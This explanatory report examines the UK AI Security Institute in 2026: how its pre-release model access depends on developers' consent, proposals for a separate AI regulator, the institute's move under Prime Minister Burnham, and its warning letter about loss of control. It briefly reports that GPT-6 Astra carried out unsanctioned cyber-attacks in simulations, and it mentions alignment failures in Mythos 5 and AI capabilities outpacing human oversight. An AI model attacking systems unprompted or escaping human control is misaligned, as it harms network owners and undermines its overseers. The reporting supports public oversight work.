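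A model that can break into a well-defended network for a criminal can also do it without being asked. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. About two months later the institute reported that the same model had succeeded on Zero Energy, where its task was to break in.

"Security" is therefore a reasonable word for the harm, but it describes the cause poorly. The institute still studied that cause under its new name. On 23 October it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, with a title that mentioned "alignment failures".

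### Access by consent

In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Three months later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

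Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days and concludes that it can no longer take early access for granted.

Anthropic's first refusal became public before Politico's report, so it is unclear whether the company acted on its own or already knew what Washington wanted. Many commentators believed ministers had chosen the word "security" partly to reassure the Trump administration. If so, the name did not protect the institute in September.

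The American reviews could not easily have replaced the British ones. The institute's US counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's own budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Developers' consent affects how early and how thoroughly the institute can test. The institute could switch off the cyber filters on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only because the companies treated it as a trusted partner. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a month after access returned and shortly before the model went on sale. Without OpenAI's help, staff would have had to wait for the public version, whose safeguards refuse this kind of work, and would have learned more about the safeguards than about the model's ability.

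Rishi Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But as long as access is voluntary, companies decide whether anyone else can check their work.

A law could require developers to share models as a condition of selling them in Britain. It would be less useful against a company willing to delay its British launch, or against an American order not to share.

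### Who should hold the legal powers

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to end the reliance on goodwill. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee found ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. They included the lack of any power to access models, independently verify developers' safety claims or stop dangerous development, and the lack of a duty to report incidents.

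The committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the institute, which could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could stop a developer from releasing its model if the developer refused to have its claims checked.

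The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) suggested making the institute the regulator because of its technical expertise. The institute would have enforced a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. Giving it this role would keep two public bodies from competing for the same few specialists.

The July incident strengthens the committee's case for keeping the institute separate from the regulator, whether or not MPs had it in mind. The institute runs high-risk tests, so if it had also been the regulator, it would have had to investigate its own failure and decide whether to suspend its own work. Developers may also be more open about a model's faults with a body that cannot punish them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also recommended a separate body.

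Ministers were more cautious. In October the AI minister, Narayan, promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. He said ministers would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the government had promised only to consider, explore or look at each measure, with "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

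Polo also warned that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. Such a duty would probably not have covered the July incident, because the institute, Anthropic and an open-source project are not operators of essential services. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill follows the same pattern. It would require serious attacks on services such as health, energy and water to be reported within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

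Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access by giving it more to do. They want it to support Britain's market for AI assurance. It could develop its testing software, Inspect, into an industry standard and help define the capabilities firms need to check AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body would then certify those firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on how to verify international agreements on AI and how to trace what AI agents do.

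They acknowledge that this would go beyond security research and that ministers would have to widen the mandate. It might also lead the institute to deal with bias again, since the assurance market includes bias audits. But they warn against overstretching its technical staff and say it should not become a research funder, though it already funds research through the Alignment Project. Their plan would also need money, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* noted that the autumn Budget contained no dedicated funding for the government's existing assurance plans.

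### Closer to the prime minister

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and at the same time set up an AI Taskforce in his own office to lead the government's strategy. Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser on 23 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete now shared the title of director with Nate Burnikell.

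The reorganisation risked driving away the scarce specialists the institute depends on. Hogarth, still its chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The reorganisation may also have slowed the institute's dealings with Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a July request for a meeting was confirmed only that week.

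The autumn Budget gave the institute another £120 million, equal to half of the £240 million already planned for the four years to 2029/30. It is unclear how many years the new money will cover. It was part of more than £415 million for AI security, of which £165 million went to a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative with its own laboratory and the rest to cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic were to give the initiative up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, so it will depend on the companies, as the institute does.

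On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham, and Downing Street published their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. They warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

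They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This judgement about the future rests on less direct evidence than the cyber results. Burnham was less tentative when he presented it to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and told them that the world was at a "tipping point".

The prime minister also discussed a more immediate threat, a cyber-attack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. He said the attackers had used AI. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. But his central principle was that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Loss of control, which officials had left out of the press release on the renaming, was now his main argument for international action on AI.

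Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four aims for the compact: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. The institute would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

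The government asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations, so it still relied on their cooperation. The compact would also need support from other governments, above all the American one. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.
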